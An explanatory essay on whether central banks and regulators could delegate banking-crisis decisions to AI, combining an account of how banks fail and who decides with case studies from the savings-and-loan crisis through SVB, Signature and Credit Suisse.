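# Can High-Stakes Financial and Institutional Decisions Be Delegated to AI?

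## What authorities decide in a banking crisis, and what delegation means

In a banking crisis, depositors and other lenders withdraw money from banks faster than the banks can raise it, or banks lose more than their owners have put in. Public authorities then have to decide, sometimes overnight or over a weekend, whether to close a bank, sell it, lend to it or guarantee its debts. They decide with incomplete figures, and depositors, taxpayers and other banks bear the losses from a mistake. AI systems already help staff at central banks and regulators read documents, sort data and write code. Whether an authority could also let such a system make one of these decisions is a separate question, and the answer may differ between decisions.

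### How a bank fails

A bank gets most of its funding from deposits, which customers can withdraw on demand, and puts most of that money into mortgages, business loans and bonds that are repaid over years. This works as long as only a few customers want their money on any one day.

Take a bank with $100 of assets: $10 in cash and $90 in loans. It owes depositors $92. The remaining $8 is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. Suppose depositors ask for $30 in one day. The bank pays out its $10 of cash and needs another $20. It is illiquid, meaning that it cannot pay today, although it owns more than it owes. If the only buyers for its loans offer 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell almost $29 of loans to raise the $20, and it loses more than $8.50 on the sale. That loss wipes out the equity, so the run has made the bank insolvent, meaning that it now owes more than it owns.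 If the central bank had lent the $20 against the loans, the bank would have kept its loans and its $8 of equity.

Suppose instead that borrowers will never repay $9 of the loans. The bank's assets are then worth $91 and it owes depositors $92, so it is insolvent even though it still has cash. An emergency loan would mostly help the quickest depositors withdraw their money before the loss falls on everyone else.

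On the night of a run, these two banks can look much the same. Most loans have no quoted price. A bond a bank bought when interest rates were low may pay in full in ten years but sell for far less than its face value today. Whether a bank is solvent therefore depends partly on how officials value its assets, and they have to choose a valuation before they know what those assets will pay.

Deposit guarantees exist to stop people from running. The limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account ownership in the United States, and €100,000 in the European Union. Any amount above the limit is an uninsured deposit. Depositors can lose that money, and because a bank pays whoever comes first, they have good reason to withdraw it early.

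### Who decides what

Five kinds of body share the work. The supervisor examines banks while they are open and orders them to fix problems. The deposit guarantor, or deposit insurer, repays depositors up to the insured limit. The resolution authority runs resolution, the legal process of closing, selling, splitting or recapitalising a failing bank. The central bank provides emergency lending, or lending of last resort, to banks and markets that cannot borrow elsewhere. It lends against collateral, which it keeps if the borrower does not repay. The finance ministry is accountable for public money.

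Countries combine these jobs differently. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is both deposit guarantor and resolution authority, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank and one of several supervisors. The Bank of England supervises banks, lends to them and resolves them, while a separate scheme repays depositors. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks, the Single Resolution Board resolves them, and national schemes repay depositors.

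| Decision | Who usually takes it | What it turns on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the bank weak | Supervisor | Loan losses, funding, quality of management |
| Declare it failing | Supervisor or licensing agency, in some systems the resolution authority | Whether the bank still meets the legal conditions for staying open, or soon will not |
| Choose how to resolve it | Resolution authority | Cost to the guarantee fund, whether a buyer exists, effects on payments and other banks |
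| Lend or refuse | Central bank | Solvency, value of the collateral, danger to other borrowers |
| Protect depositors beyond the legal limit | Several bodies together, usually with the finance ministry | Risk of wider runs against public cost and future risk-taking |

These decisions do not always come in the same order. A central bank may lend to a bank weeks before anyone declares it failing, or lend to other banks after that one has closed. A supervisor who finds that a bank is weak may also leave it open, even when the rules allow or require action. This is called forbearance, and it costs little if the bank recovers but a lot if it doesn't.

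US law requires the FDIC to choose the resolution that costs its fund least (the least-cost test). The systemic risk exception lets the authorities set that test aside when following it would endanger the financial system. Using the exception protects people whom the law had left exposed, and banks and large depositors may then take more risk because they expect the same treatment again, a problem economists call moral hazard. The tasks on the list therefore differ in kind. Checking whether a bank's capital has fallen below a legal minimum is close to measurement, at least once someone has valued the assets, while deciding how much future moral hazard to accept in exchange for immediate calm requires a choice between aims.

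### Five degrees of handing over

Delegation means giving a system the power to make a decision, so that its output takes effect unless someone stops it. An authority can also use AI in several more limited ways. A bank's request for an emergency loan at six in the evening illustrates these options.

| Degree | What the system does | What the official does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informs | Values the collateral and charts the deposit outflow | Forms a view and decides |
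| Recommends | Proposes a loan, with amount and terms | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the loan and pays it out on a yes | Says yes or no |
| Acts unless vetoed | Pays out at eight o'clock if nobody objects | May object before eight |
| Acts alone | Pays out | Learns of it afterwards |

Formally, a decision is delegated once the system can act unless an official vetoes it. If the official is asleep, in another meeting or undecided, the money still goes out, whereas a system that needs approval would have to wait. In practice the distinction is less clear. An official with twenty minutes and no independent figures may approve whatever the system proposes, and a veto offers little control if the veto period is too short for anyone to check the collateral. For human review to be meaningful, the official needs the information, time and power to reject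 an output.

An authority can delegate each step to a different degree. In their working paper *AI and the Fed*, Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025) give examples from bank supervision. A system could provide information by computing a vulnerability score for each bank from its financial ratios and past examination notes. It could then recommend when to examine the bank and with how many staff. They keep people in charge of the decision, with AI as a complement to expert judgement.

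Even a system that only informs officials has some influence, because the figures it selects narrow what they are likely to consider. Mustacchi (2026) raises this point about monetary policy in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* She notes that the ECB already uses AI to collect, clean and analyse data, and asks who remains accountable for the judgements based on the results.

### Rules, models and agents

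"AI" covers systems that fail in different ways. The oldest form of automatic decision involves no AI. It is a fixed rule, a formula or threshold that people wrote down in advance. Under US banking law, for example, once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, its supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or to justify another course. Anyone can read such a rule and predict the outcome, but it applies only to situations that the people who wrote it anticipated.

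Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson take their example from interest rates. The Taylor rule, in its original form, sets the central bank's rate in percent as

rate = 2 + inflation + ½ (inflation − 2) + ½ (output gap),

where the output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than its normal capacity. In March 2020 the Fed cut rates to near zero, well beyond what the rule would have prescribed. The pandemic had barely reached the inflation and output figures that the rule works from. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson read the episode as a case of human discretion rightly overriding a model. It is good evidence against a formula with two inputs. It is weaker evidence against a system that also reads the news and daily payments data, and a single successful override leaves open how often overrides go wrong.

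A predictive model uses past cases to estimate the chance of an event, such as a bank failing within a year. Early-warning models do this, some with ordinary statistics and others with machine learning, in which a program finds the pattern in the data without a person specifying its form. Someone still has to decide how high the estimated chance must be before the authority acts. A lower threshold catches more failing banks but also leads the authority to act against more sound ones. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) points out that accurate models often combine many variables in ways that hide which of them drove the result, while an authority that refuses a licence must be able to explain why. An authority that closes a bank should have to explain its decision at least as fully.

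A general-purpose language model learns from very large amounts of text and replies in text. It can summarise an examination report, compare two rescue plans or draft a case for either. When connected to software tools, it becomes an AI agent, which can query a database, send an instruction or move money. In *AI*, a speech she gave as a Fed governor, Cook (2025) said that older technology mostly automated routine tasks whose steps people had fixed beforehand, while AI could help with work that involves judgement and has no such steps.

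That flexibility makes these models hard to check. They can produce fluent but false statements, and rewording a question can change the answer. Past crises are poor tests because a model's training data probably includes how each famous failure ended, so a model that appears to predict the failures of 2008 may be reproducing what was in that data. Cook cites research by Leland Crane, Akhil Karra and Paul Soto, who found that language models show this look-ahead bias and often confuse economic figures as first published with later revisions.

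### What central banks and regulators use AI for now

In July 2025 Cook said that the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, "is not using AI in developing or setting policy" and that staff use it for writing, coding and research. She made no comparable statement about emergency lending or bank supervision, which the Fed's Board and the twelve regional Reserve Banks handle.

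AI use below that line has spread quickly. Governor Michael Barr told an audience in Singapore in November 2025 that central banks must speed up their own adoption, according to Orrick's *Fed’s Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks* (2025). Three months later Waller (2026), in *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, described a common AI platform open to every Reserve Bank employee. He said that using AI is "not optional" and is part of staff performance goals. Staff use the platform to draw themes from background papers, excluding FOMC material, and he insisted that people make the decisions. Some limits are strict, and American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails* quotes him as saying that he may not use AI even to clean up his own email.

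In Waller's example closest to policy, analysts use AI to find themes and shifts of mood in large volumes of notes from conversations with businesses and community leaders. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson list information from regional contacts among the inputs to FOMC decisions. If the themes AI finds are included in the committee's papers, AI already informs rate-setting in the mildest of the five degrees, whether or not members use it in the meeting itself.

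Other central banks describe a similar division of labour. The Bank of Russia's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said in April 2026 that the bank uses AI in routine work and initial data analysis, but not in discussing or deciding monetary policy, as TASS's *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis* reports. The ECB's bank supervisors have tools including Athena for analysing text, NAVI for mapping who owns a bank and Heimdall for checks on its managers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority built a system that searches thousands of transcripts of banks' earnings calls for signs of trouble. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson, who describe both the ECB and Hong Kong systems, say that the risks the Hong Kong system identifies match real episodes such as the US bank failures of 2023. This is encouraging, though matching known episodes is easier than warning of a new one.

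They also estimated how much of the Fed's work current tools could speed up. They classified 7,820 tasks by whether a language-model tool could halve the time needed without loss of quality. They estimated that it could not for 5,290 tasks, about two thirds, and that the tool alone would be enough for another 1,319. These are estimates of time saved, and they are weak evidence of whether the tool could take over the decision that a task serves.

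The Cambridge survey was wider, covering 130 central banks and other financial authorities and several hundred firms. It was conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Forty percent of firms reported advanced adoption, meaning that they were at least scaling AI up across the organisation, compared with 20 percent of authorities. Another 48 percent of authorities were still exploring AI or hardly using it. Part of the gap between firms and authorities reflects which authorities answered, since 17 of 51 in advanced economies had reached the advanced stage, against 8 of 79 in emerging and developing ones.

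The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed authorities on 28 uses of AI. Of the 107 that answered on systemic risk monitoring, 21 had a pilot or a working system, and only four of those systems were fully deployed. Of the 89 that answered on banks' solvency and liquidity, 15 had a pilot or a working system, and five of those systems were fully deployed. The survey did not cover closing a bank, choosing how to resolve one or making an emergency loan, so we cannot tell from it whether any authority uses AI for those decisions.

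The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct and markets, comes closest to delegation. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" and plans a "first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions. The agent would process a billion rows of data a day so that human supervisors could work on harder cases. In an earlier speech, covered by PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, presented the idea as something to use together with the regulator's own supervisory judgement. Supervising could mean anything from flagging odd trades to opening a case without human involvement. The FCA's public description does not specify which, and it does not give the agent power to penalise a firm.

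None of the authorities named here has announced an AI system whose output closes a bank, releases an emergency loan or sets an interest rate. Private financial firms have gone further in using AI agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, in which 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

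### The arguments for and against delegation

Supporters' first argument for delegation is speed. Depositors can move their money from a phone in seconds, and an authority that needs a day to gather figures and convene a board may find the deposits already gone. The pace will probably increase. In a review for the FCA, Sheldon Mills expects consumers to hand their finances to AI agents that act within agreed limits, and he counts people's reluctance to switch providers among the problems these agents could solve. That reluctance helps banks fund long loans with deposits. Mills told the Financial Times that regulators will need AI of their own to keep up: "It is an arms race" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026). Supporters also expect more consistency, since one system can apply the same standard to small and large banks, in calm periods and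 in a panic. Finally, they argue that software has no career to protect and no former colleagues at the bank, whereas an official who closes a bank faces its owners, their lawyers and perhaps the local member of the legislature, and one who waits may have changed jobs before the loss appears.

Opponents answer that there are too few cases to learn from. Severe banking crises are rare, and they differ in which assets went bad and how fear spread. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson warn that models trained mostly on ordinary periods might miss or misjudge a build-up of systemic risk. Policy problems also often have no single right answer, they write. There is no agreed way to weigh a dollar of the guarantee fund against a local employer that cannot meet its payroll or the moral hazard that a rescue leaves behind, and someone would have to settle that before telling a system what to pursue. Opponents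 also point to the mandate, the legal authority that a legislature gives to particular people. In July 2026, senators questioned the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, about outside advisers he had appointed to study the economic effects of AI. "We're the ones that have the dual mandate," he said, meaning the Fed's twin goals of high employment and stable prices, according to FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans*. The advisers were human, but his answer would apply to advice from software too. On this view, a depositor who loses savings or a taxpayer who pays for a rescue is entitled to an answer from an official who can be removed from office.

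## What human judgement did in past bank failures

When they consider how officials behave under pressure, supporters of delegation think of supervisors who wait too long, while opponents think of people who find a solution nobody had planned. Past bank failures include examples of both, sometimes in the same case. This section covers five episodes from the 1980s to 2023, including what officials knew, what they decided, whether their judgement helped or hurt, and whether anyone could have written the decision down beforehand as a rule.

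This section covers two kinds of judgement. Examiners exercise supervisory judgement over months or years, as they watch an open bank and decide how to grade it and when to force a change. Emergency judgement begins once money is already leaving the bank, when a few people have a night or a weekend to agree on what to do. The five cases give a skewed picture because all of them ended in a failure or a rescue. They leave out banks that a supervisor made shrink in time, since no inquiry report is written about those.

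### Savings and loans: a decade of waiting

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American lenders that took savings deposits and made home loans, mostly for thirty years at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. By 1982 much of the industry was insolvent if its mortgages were valued at market prices. Officials at the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised the thrifts, knew this, and knew that the thrifts' deposit insurer had only about $6 billion in reserve. A 1983 estimate put the cost of paying off insured depositors at insolvent thrifts at roughly $25 billion.

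Regulators chose forbearance, letting weak thrifts stay open. The Bank Board lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 4 percent in 1980 and to 3 percent in 1982, and when thrifts sold loans at a loss, it let them spread the loss over many years. Congress gave thrifts wider lending powers. Both were betting that interest rates would fall and the thrifts would recover, and some did. In others, the owners had almost nothing of their own left to lose, so they used insured deposits to finance speculative property. They kept the gain if a project succeeded, and the insurer covered the loss if it failed. Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 thrifts failed. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, economists at the FDIC, later put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

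Politics prolonged regulators' delay in at least one case. In April 1987 five US senators met regulators to discuss Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised about $1.3 million for their campaigns and causes. That spring, examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln. Instead, the Bank Board took the case away from their office, and Lincoln stayed open until April 1989. Its failure cost roughly $3 billion.

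A closure rule would have been easy to write, and in 1991 Congress wrote one for banks and thrifts, known as prompt corrective action. But the Bank Board already had a capital minimum in 1980, and it lowered that minimum when too many thrifts fell below it. The senators could not have swayed a machine that enforced the original 5 percent. However, the machine would have closed hundreds of thrifts whose depositors the insurer could not pay, so Congress would have had to find the money first. The gap between $25 billion and $153 billion also overstates the cost of delay, because a later slump in property prices caused part of the loss, and closing so many thrifts at once in 1983 might have pushed prices down too.

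### Sweden 1992: a guarantee and a bad bank

Sweden removed its limits on bank lending in 1985, and banks lent heavily against commercial property. Property prices collapsed from 1990. By September 1992 Nordbanken, which the state largely owned, needed a second rescue, and another large bank, Gota, was failing. Nobody knew how big the losses were, because hardly any buildings were being sold and there were few prices to base an estimate on.

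On 24 September the centre-right government announced that the state would guarantee everything the banks owed to depositors and other creditors, but not shareholders' investments. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, supported the guarantee. Their support mattered as much as the wording, because foreign lenders needed to believe that the next government would honour the promise too. Banks that wanted capital from the state had to show officials their accounts, and the officials sorted them by whether they were likely to recover. SEB, one of the largest banks, applied for help but then raised the money from its own shareholders.

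The government also split the weakest banks in two. Loans that Nordbanken had booked at 67 billion kronor went to a new state-owned company, Securum, which received enough capital to absorb the losses on them. If a fifth of a bank's loans are doubtful and outsiders can't tell which, they distrust the whole bank and won't lend to it. Once the doubtful loans are gone, the remaining bank can borrow and lend again, while the "bad bank" can sell buildings slowly because it has no depositors who might withdraw their money. Securum finished its work in 1997, years ahead of plan.

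Mellon Bank in Pittsburgh had already used the idea in 1988, when it moved its own bad loans into a separate company. Applying it to a national banking crisis was still largely improvised, but EU law has listed the separation of bad assets among the standard resolution tools since 2014. So some choices that look like invention can become rules once somebody has tried them. The hardest part, deciding what the state should pay for loans without a market price, remained a matter of judgement. The upfront cost was about 65 billion kronor, close to 4 percent of a year's national output, and later calculations that subtract what the state recovered give half of that or less. Luck also contributed, as Sweden let its currency fall that November, exports grew, and property prices recovered while Securum was selling.

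### Lehman Brothers: a refusal and its disputed reason

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank with about $639 billion of assets and no comparable base of insured deposits. It depended on short-term loans that lenders could decline to renew from one day to the next. In March 2008, the Fed had helped finance the sale of a smaller rival, Bear Stearns. On 12 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, called the heads of the big Wall Street firms together and told them the government would not provide public money to rescue Lehman.

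By Sunday the bankers had a plan to finance Lehman's worst property assets while Barclays, a British bank, bought the rest. But someone had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed. Barclays could not do that without a shareholder vote, which the British regulator would not waive. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer, and a large money-market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Investors then pulled money from similar funds across the country.

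Officials have given different reasons for the refusal. The law at the time let the Fed lend to a firm like Lehman in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was secured to the lending Reserve Bank's satisfaction. A week after the bankruptcy, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure, which sounded like a decision to let it fail. He, Paulson and Geithner later said they had no legal power to save Lehman because it lacked the collateral. In 2010 Bernanke told the official crisis inquiry that he regretted his earlier wording. The economist Laurence Ball reviewed the documents for his book *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He concluded that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan to keep it going, and found no evidence that officials had checked before they decided. Officials reply that the collateral was worth far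 less than Lehman claimed, and that lending during a run, with no likely buyer for the firm, would only have paid off the creditors who withdrew first.

The people who applied the written rule still disagree with outside experts about what it allowed. A calculation made that weekend and kept on file would have narrowed the dispute. An automated system has a modest advantage here because it can store the figures it used and the result it reached. But it would have had the same difficulty valuing Lehman's property assets, which had no reliable price.

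### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature: 8 to 13 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those customers accumulated cash, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Over 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to draw down their accounts. Signature Bank in New York had $88.6 billion of deposits, 90 percent of them uninsured, and did sizeable business with cryptocurrency firms. About 60 of its clients held more than $250 million each, and together they accounted for about 40 percent of deposits.

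On Wednesday, 8 March, Silvergate, a Californian bank for crypto companies, announced that it would liquidate. The same day, SVB disclosed that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB a few hours later.

SVB's shares crashed when the market opened on Thursday. By the end of the day, customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). That was a quarter of all deposits and almost three times the bank's equity. According to California's closure order, SVB ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million.

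On Friday morning customers asked to withdraw another $100 billion. SVB had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow at the discount window, the Fed's standing lending facility for banks, and it did not have the necessary collateral in place. California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC to take it over. The FDIC said it would treat depositors as the law prescribes. Insured depositors would have their money by Monday, and uninsured depositors would get a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest.

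| Bank | Withdrawals | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachovia, 2008 | About $10 billion | 8 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days |
| SVB, 2023 | Over $40 billion, with $100 billion more queued | 1 day, and the next morning |
| Signature, 2023 | Requests for 20 percent of deposits | 1 day, mostly the afternoon |

The run had reached New York by then. *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (FDIC, 2023) recounts that at noon on Friday, Signature's president was still rejecting examiners' worries about uninsured deposits. Customers started to run that afternoon, and the bank struggled to work out how much it needed to borrow. It approached the Federal Home Loan Bank of New York, a cooperative that lends to its member banks, too late in the day, and it had pledged too little collateral to the Fed. Officials at the two lenders then agreed that the New York Fed's claim on the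 collateral would rank ahead of the Home Loan Bank's, and Signature got its discount-window loan just before the Fed's payment system closed. The two lenders had to trust each other's account of the collateral within a few hours, and no emergency plan at Signature had provided for that.

On Saturday the FDIC cut Signature's overall grade from 2, meaning satisfactory, to 5, the worst. It was also looking for a buyer for SVB. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg later told the Senate that the agency had received two bids. The board of one bidder had not approved its offer, and the other bid would have cost the insurance fund more than liquidating the bank.

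By Sunday afternoon, Signature's customers had queued as much as $7.9 billion of payments for Monday morning. The FDIC thought the bank could raise at most $3 billion. Managers were still counting loans as collateral that the New York Fed had been refusing for months, and they produced an accurate list of their unpledged bonds only that day. New York's regulator closed the bank that evening, within 53 hours of SVB's failure. The Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor at both banks, including those with large deposits. San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank* described this step as sweeping. On Monday, 13 March, customers of both banks could access all their money through temporary banks that the FDIC had set up.

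Barney Frank, a former congressman who sat on Signature Bank's board, said that regulators had closed a solvent bank to send a message about crypto. New York's regulator denied this and said that the bank had failed to supply reliable data. The FDIC's figures support closure, though the agency has a stake in the answer. Any system deciding that Sunday would have worked from the same misstated reports, unless it could check the bank's collateral independently.

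The benefit of protecting large depositors is harder to judge. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated its loss at about $16.1 billion on SVB, down from an initial estimate of $20 billion, and about $2.4 billion on Signature. It attributed about $15.8 billion of the combined loss to covering uninsured deposits and charged that amount to other banks through a special levy. The guarantee may have stopped runs at dozens of banks on the Monday after SVB failed, but it did not save First Republic, which failed on 1 May. First Citizens agreed to buy much of SVB two weeks after the failed weekend sale, so the FDIC was able to find a buyer when it had more time.

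The FDIC's Friday announcement followed the written rule, and Sunday's decision departed from it under the systemic risk exception. Congress had specified which officials must agree to use the exception, but not how much danger justifies using it. With a fixed threshold, such as a share of deposits leaving other banks, large depositors would have known in advance when the government would cover them, which would have added to moral hazard. Some vagueness in the rule therefore serves a purpose, which makes this decision awkward to automate.

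### Why supervisors who saw the faults did not act

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve published these figures in April 2023 in a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. According to the review, Fed staff had identified six faults in SVB's liquidity management in November 2021 but left its liquidity rating at satisfactory. They had given the bank a satisfactory rating that July and wondered whether it was reasonable to change it so quickly.

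From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own internal test of whether it could survive a loss of deposits. Barr's team concluded that this was a breach of regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate correction, but both the bank and its supervisors called the shortfall "operational". Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to repairs, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They had also planned to downgrade SVB for interest-rate risk. In mid-February 2023, Fed staff briefed the Board on SVB as an example of a large bank with significant risks to its safety.

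In this case a rule existed, and people knew the facts that should have triggered it but reclassified them. A program that issued the demand automatically whenever a bank failed its test would have done better. This is about the clearest point in favour of delegation in the five episodes, but it concerns a warning letter, which is easy to withdraw if it is wrong.

Other parts of the record are less favourable to mechanical rules. One standard measure of stable funding at the time was the ratio of "core" deposits to total assets. Core deposits excluded large fixed-term deposits and deposits gathered through brokers but included huge uninsured current accounts, so SVB looked fairly safe by that measure. The bank could also influence the figures others used. When it breached its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, it removed the breach on paper by changing the model's assumptions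 about how long customers would leave their deposits. The Fed's inspector general recommended that the Fed check whether its models for deciding how closely to examine regional banks suited large or unusual ones.

The faults at Signature were older. FDIC examiners had criticised its planning for a cash shortage since 2019, and the problem had not been resolved when the bank failed. They rated its liquidity as needing improvement but its management as satisfactory every year until 11 March 2023. The FDIC itself thinks it would have been prudent to downgrade management as early as the second half of 2021. Signature's large cash holdings had helped make the danger harder to see. It held almost $30 billion at the end of 2021, which made a lower liquidity rating difficult to defend, but only $6.1 billion a year later.

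Some of the delay came from understaffing and late reports. About 40 percent of the posts for large-bank examiners in the FDIC's New York office had been vacant or temporarily filled since 2020. Examiners took until December 2022 to finish their report on Signature's condition at the end of 2021. In at least one case, they held back the result of a newer examination because the previous year's report was not out yet. Software that drafts and compares documents could plausibly have shortened these delays without any transfer of authority.

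The outside firm that reviewed the case for the FDIC's inspector general reached similar conclusions. It counted missed chances to downgrade the bank among the causes of the loss, according to regreport.info's *Review of FDIC handling of failed Signature Bank cites missed opportunities* (2023). It also found that Signature was "well capitalized" under the legal test (FDIC OIG, 2023). Signature ran out of cash, but the closure rule that Congress wrote after the thrift disaster measured capital, so it never came close to applying.

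### Two reviews of the same delay

Barr's team admitted that the root cause of the Fed's delays was "difficult to ascertain", but described several possible causes. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to rate SVB, but its staff usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington first. Between 2017 and 2020, the bank grew while the hours scheduled for supervising it fell by over 40 percent. The Fed had also changed its approach to supervision after a 2018 law relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks. Staff said in interviews that they felt pressure to spare banks unnecessary burdens and to gather more proof before acting, though no written policy required this.

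Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, commissioned a second review from an outside firm, Starling, and presented its first findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling found supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling blamed confusion over who could decide and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It concluded that neither the 2018 changes nor instructions from Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had caused the delay in acting.

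Neither review comes from a neutral party. On its page for the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed now describes the 2023 review as rushed and limited in scope, and Barr was judging policies that his predecessor had introduced. Senators have objected to Starling. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they pointed out that Quarles had chaired another report for the firm that April, and they alleged a conflict of interest. The Fed has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot check how it ruled out the 2018 changes. Despite their different sponsors, both reviews found that supervisors had the information and acted too late, which makes this the safest conclusion.

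In October 2026 Bowman said that the Fed had issued 54 formal findings to SVB since 2019 and that none addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The 2023 review lists six findings on liquidity and one on interest-rate risk. These accounts can both be true, because those seven findings dealt with SVB's planning, testing and modelling and did not require the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits.

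Another disagreement is over whether social media fuelled the run. Barr's team wrote that it did, but consultants working on the new review found no evidence of this. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 96 percent of the online discussion appeared after SVB's failure had become inevitable. That figure depends on when one thinks the failure became inevitable, and it doesn't cover private messages between investors. If it is roughly right, though, a system that watched public posts for signs of a run would mostly have raised the alarm too late.

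The economist Amit Seru traces the delay to incentives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Bank Supervision*, an opinion piece that appeared in the Financial Times and in Arabic translation, he argues, as supporters of delegation do, that supervisors face personal consequences for a mistaken intervention but rarely for waiting. He proposes that AI analyse everything supervisors collect and flag any serious deterioration. Supervisors could still wait, but they would have to explain why. This fits the facts of SVB better than a call for more data would. But SVB already had dozens of flags, and one more could easily have made no difference. The useful part of the proposal is the duty to give reasons by a certain date, which an authority could impose without AI.

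### Credit Suisse: a plan set aside

Credit Suisse had spent years losing money and paying for scandals. In the last three months of 2022 its clients withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs more than they brought in, but it still met its capital requirements. On 15 March 2023, two days after the American depositors got their money back, the chairman of its largest shareholder said in an interview that his company would not invest more. The shares fell by as much as 30 percent that day. The Swiss National Bank offered support, and Credit Suisse announced that it would borrow up to 50 billion francs, but clients kept leaving.

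Over the following weekend, the finance ministry, the central bank and the supervisor, FINMA, pressed UBS to buy Credit Suisse. On Sunday evening they announced that UBS would pay 3 billion francs in shares for a bank whose shares had been worth more than 7 billion on Friday. The government used its constitutional emergency powers to let the sale go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It also allowed the central bank to make loans backed by a state guarantee, and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses after the first 5 billion. FINMA wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, a decision that bondholders have challenged in court.

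Unlike the Swedes in 1992, the Swiss authorities had a detailed plan. After 2008, large countries had required their biggest banks to prepare for resolution, and FINMA had the documents ready to convert Credit Suisse's debt into equity and keep the bank running. Officials decided against this because no one had ever tried it on a global bank, and they thought a week of market stress was the wrong time to try it first. They did use a state-guaranteed central bank loan. The government had announced in 2022 that it would propose a law providing for such loans, but parliament had not yet passed it.

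The sale calmed markets, and UBS gave up the state's loss guarantee that August without using it. But the sale also left Switzerland with a single giant bank whose assets are about twice the country's annual output, so the next rescue would be harder. In December 2024 a parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on Credit Suisse's managers. It also criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. Here too, a decision made without time pressure had contributed to the emergency that officials later had to resolve.

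### What hindsight hides

In the thrift crisis, at SVB and Signature, and probably at Credit Suisse, supervisors knew enough to do more than they did. Their main fault was delay, because nothing forced them to decide by a particular day and another month of evidence always seemed worth having. In a bank run the deadline is Monday morning, and officials found solutions, such as Signature's shared collateral and Sweden's bad bank, or got the authorities to agree on one. Lehman's failure shows that a deadline doesn't guarantee a solution or agreement on one. It is plausible that fixed dates and automatic consequences would help supervision most, and that the inventive part of emergency work is much harder to specify in advance.

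That reading needs some care, because everyone who reviews a failure already knows how it ended, and SVB's 31 findings now look like warnings. To judge the examiners fairly, one would also need to know how many banks with long lists of findings survived, and how often early action harmed a sound bank. The Fed's 2023 reviewers wrote that it is difficult to separate the causes of a failure on the basis of one event. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and that the authorities usually learn which data mattered only afterwards. They add that in the worst crises officials work out their specific goals as events unfold, so earlier interventions may be a poor guide.

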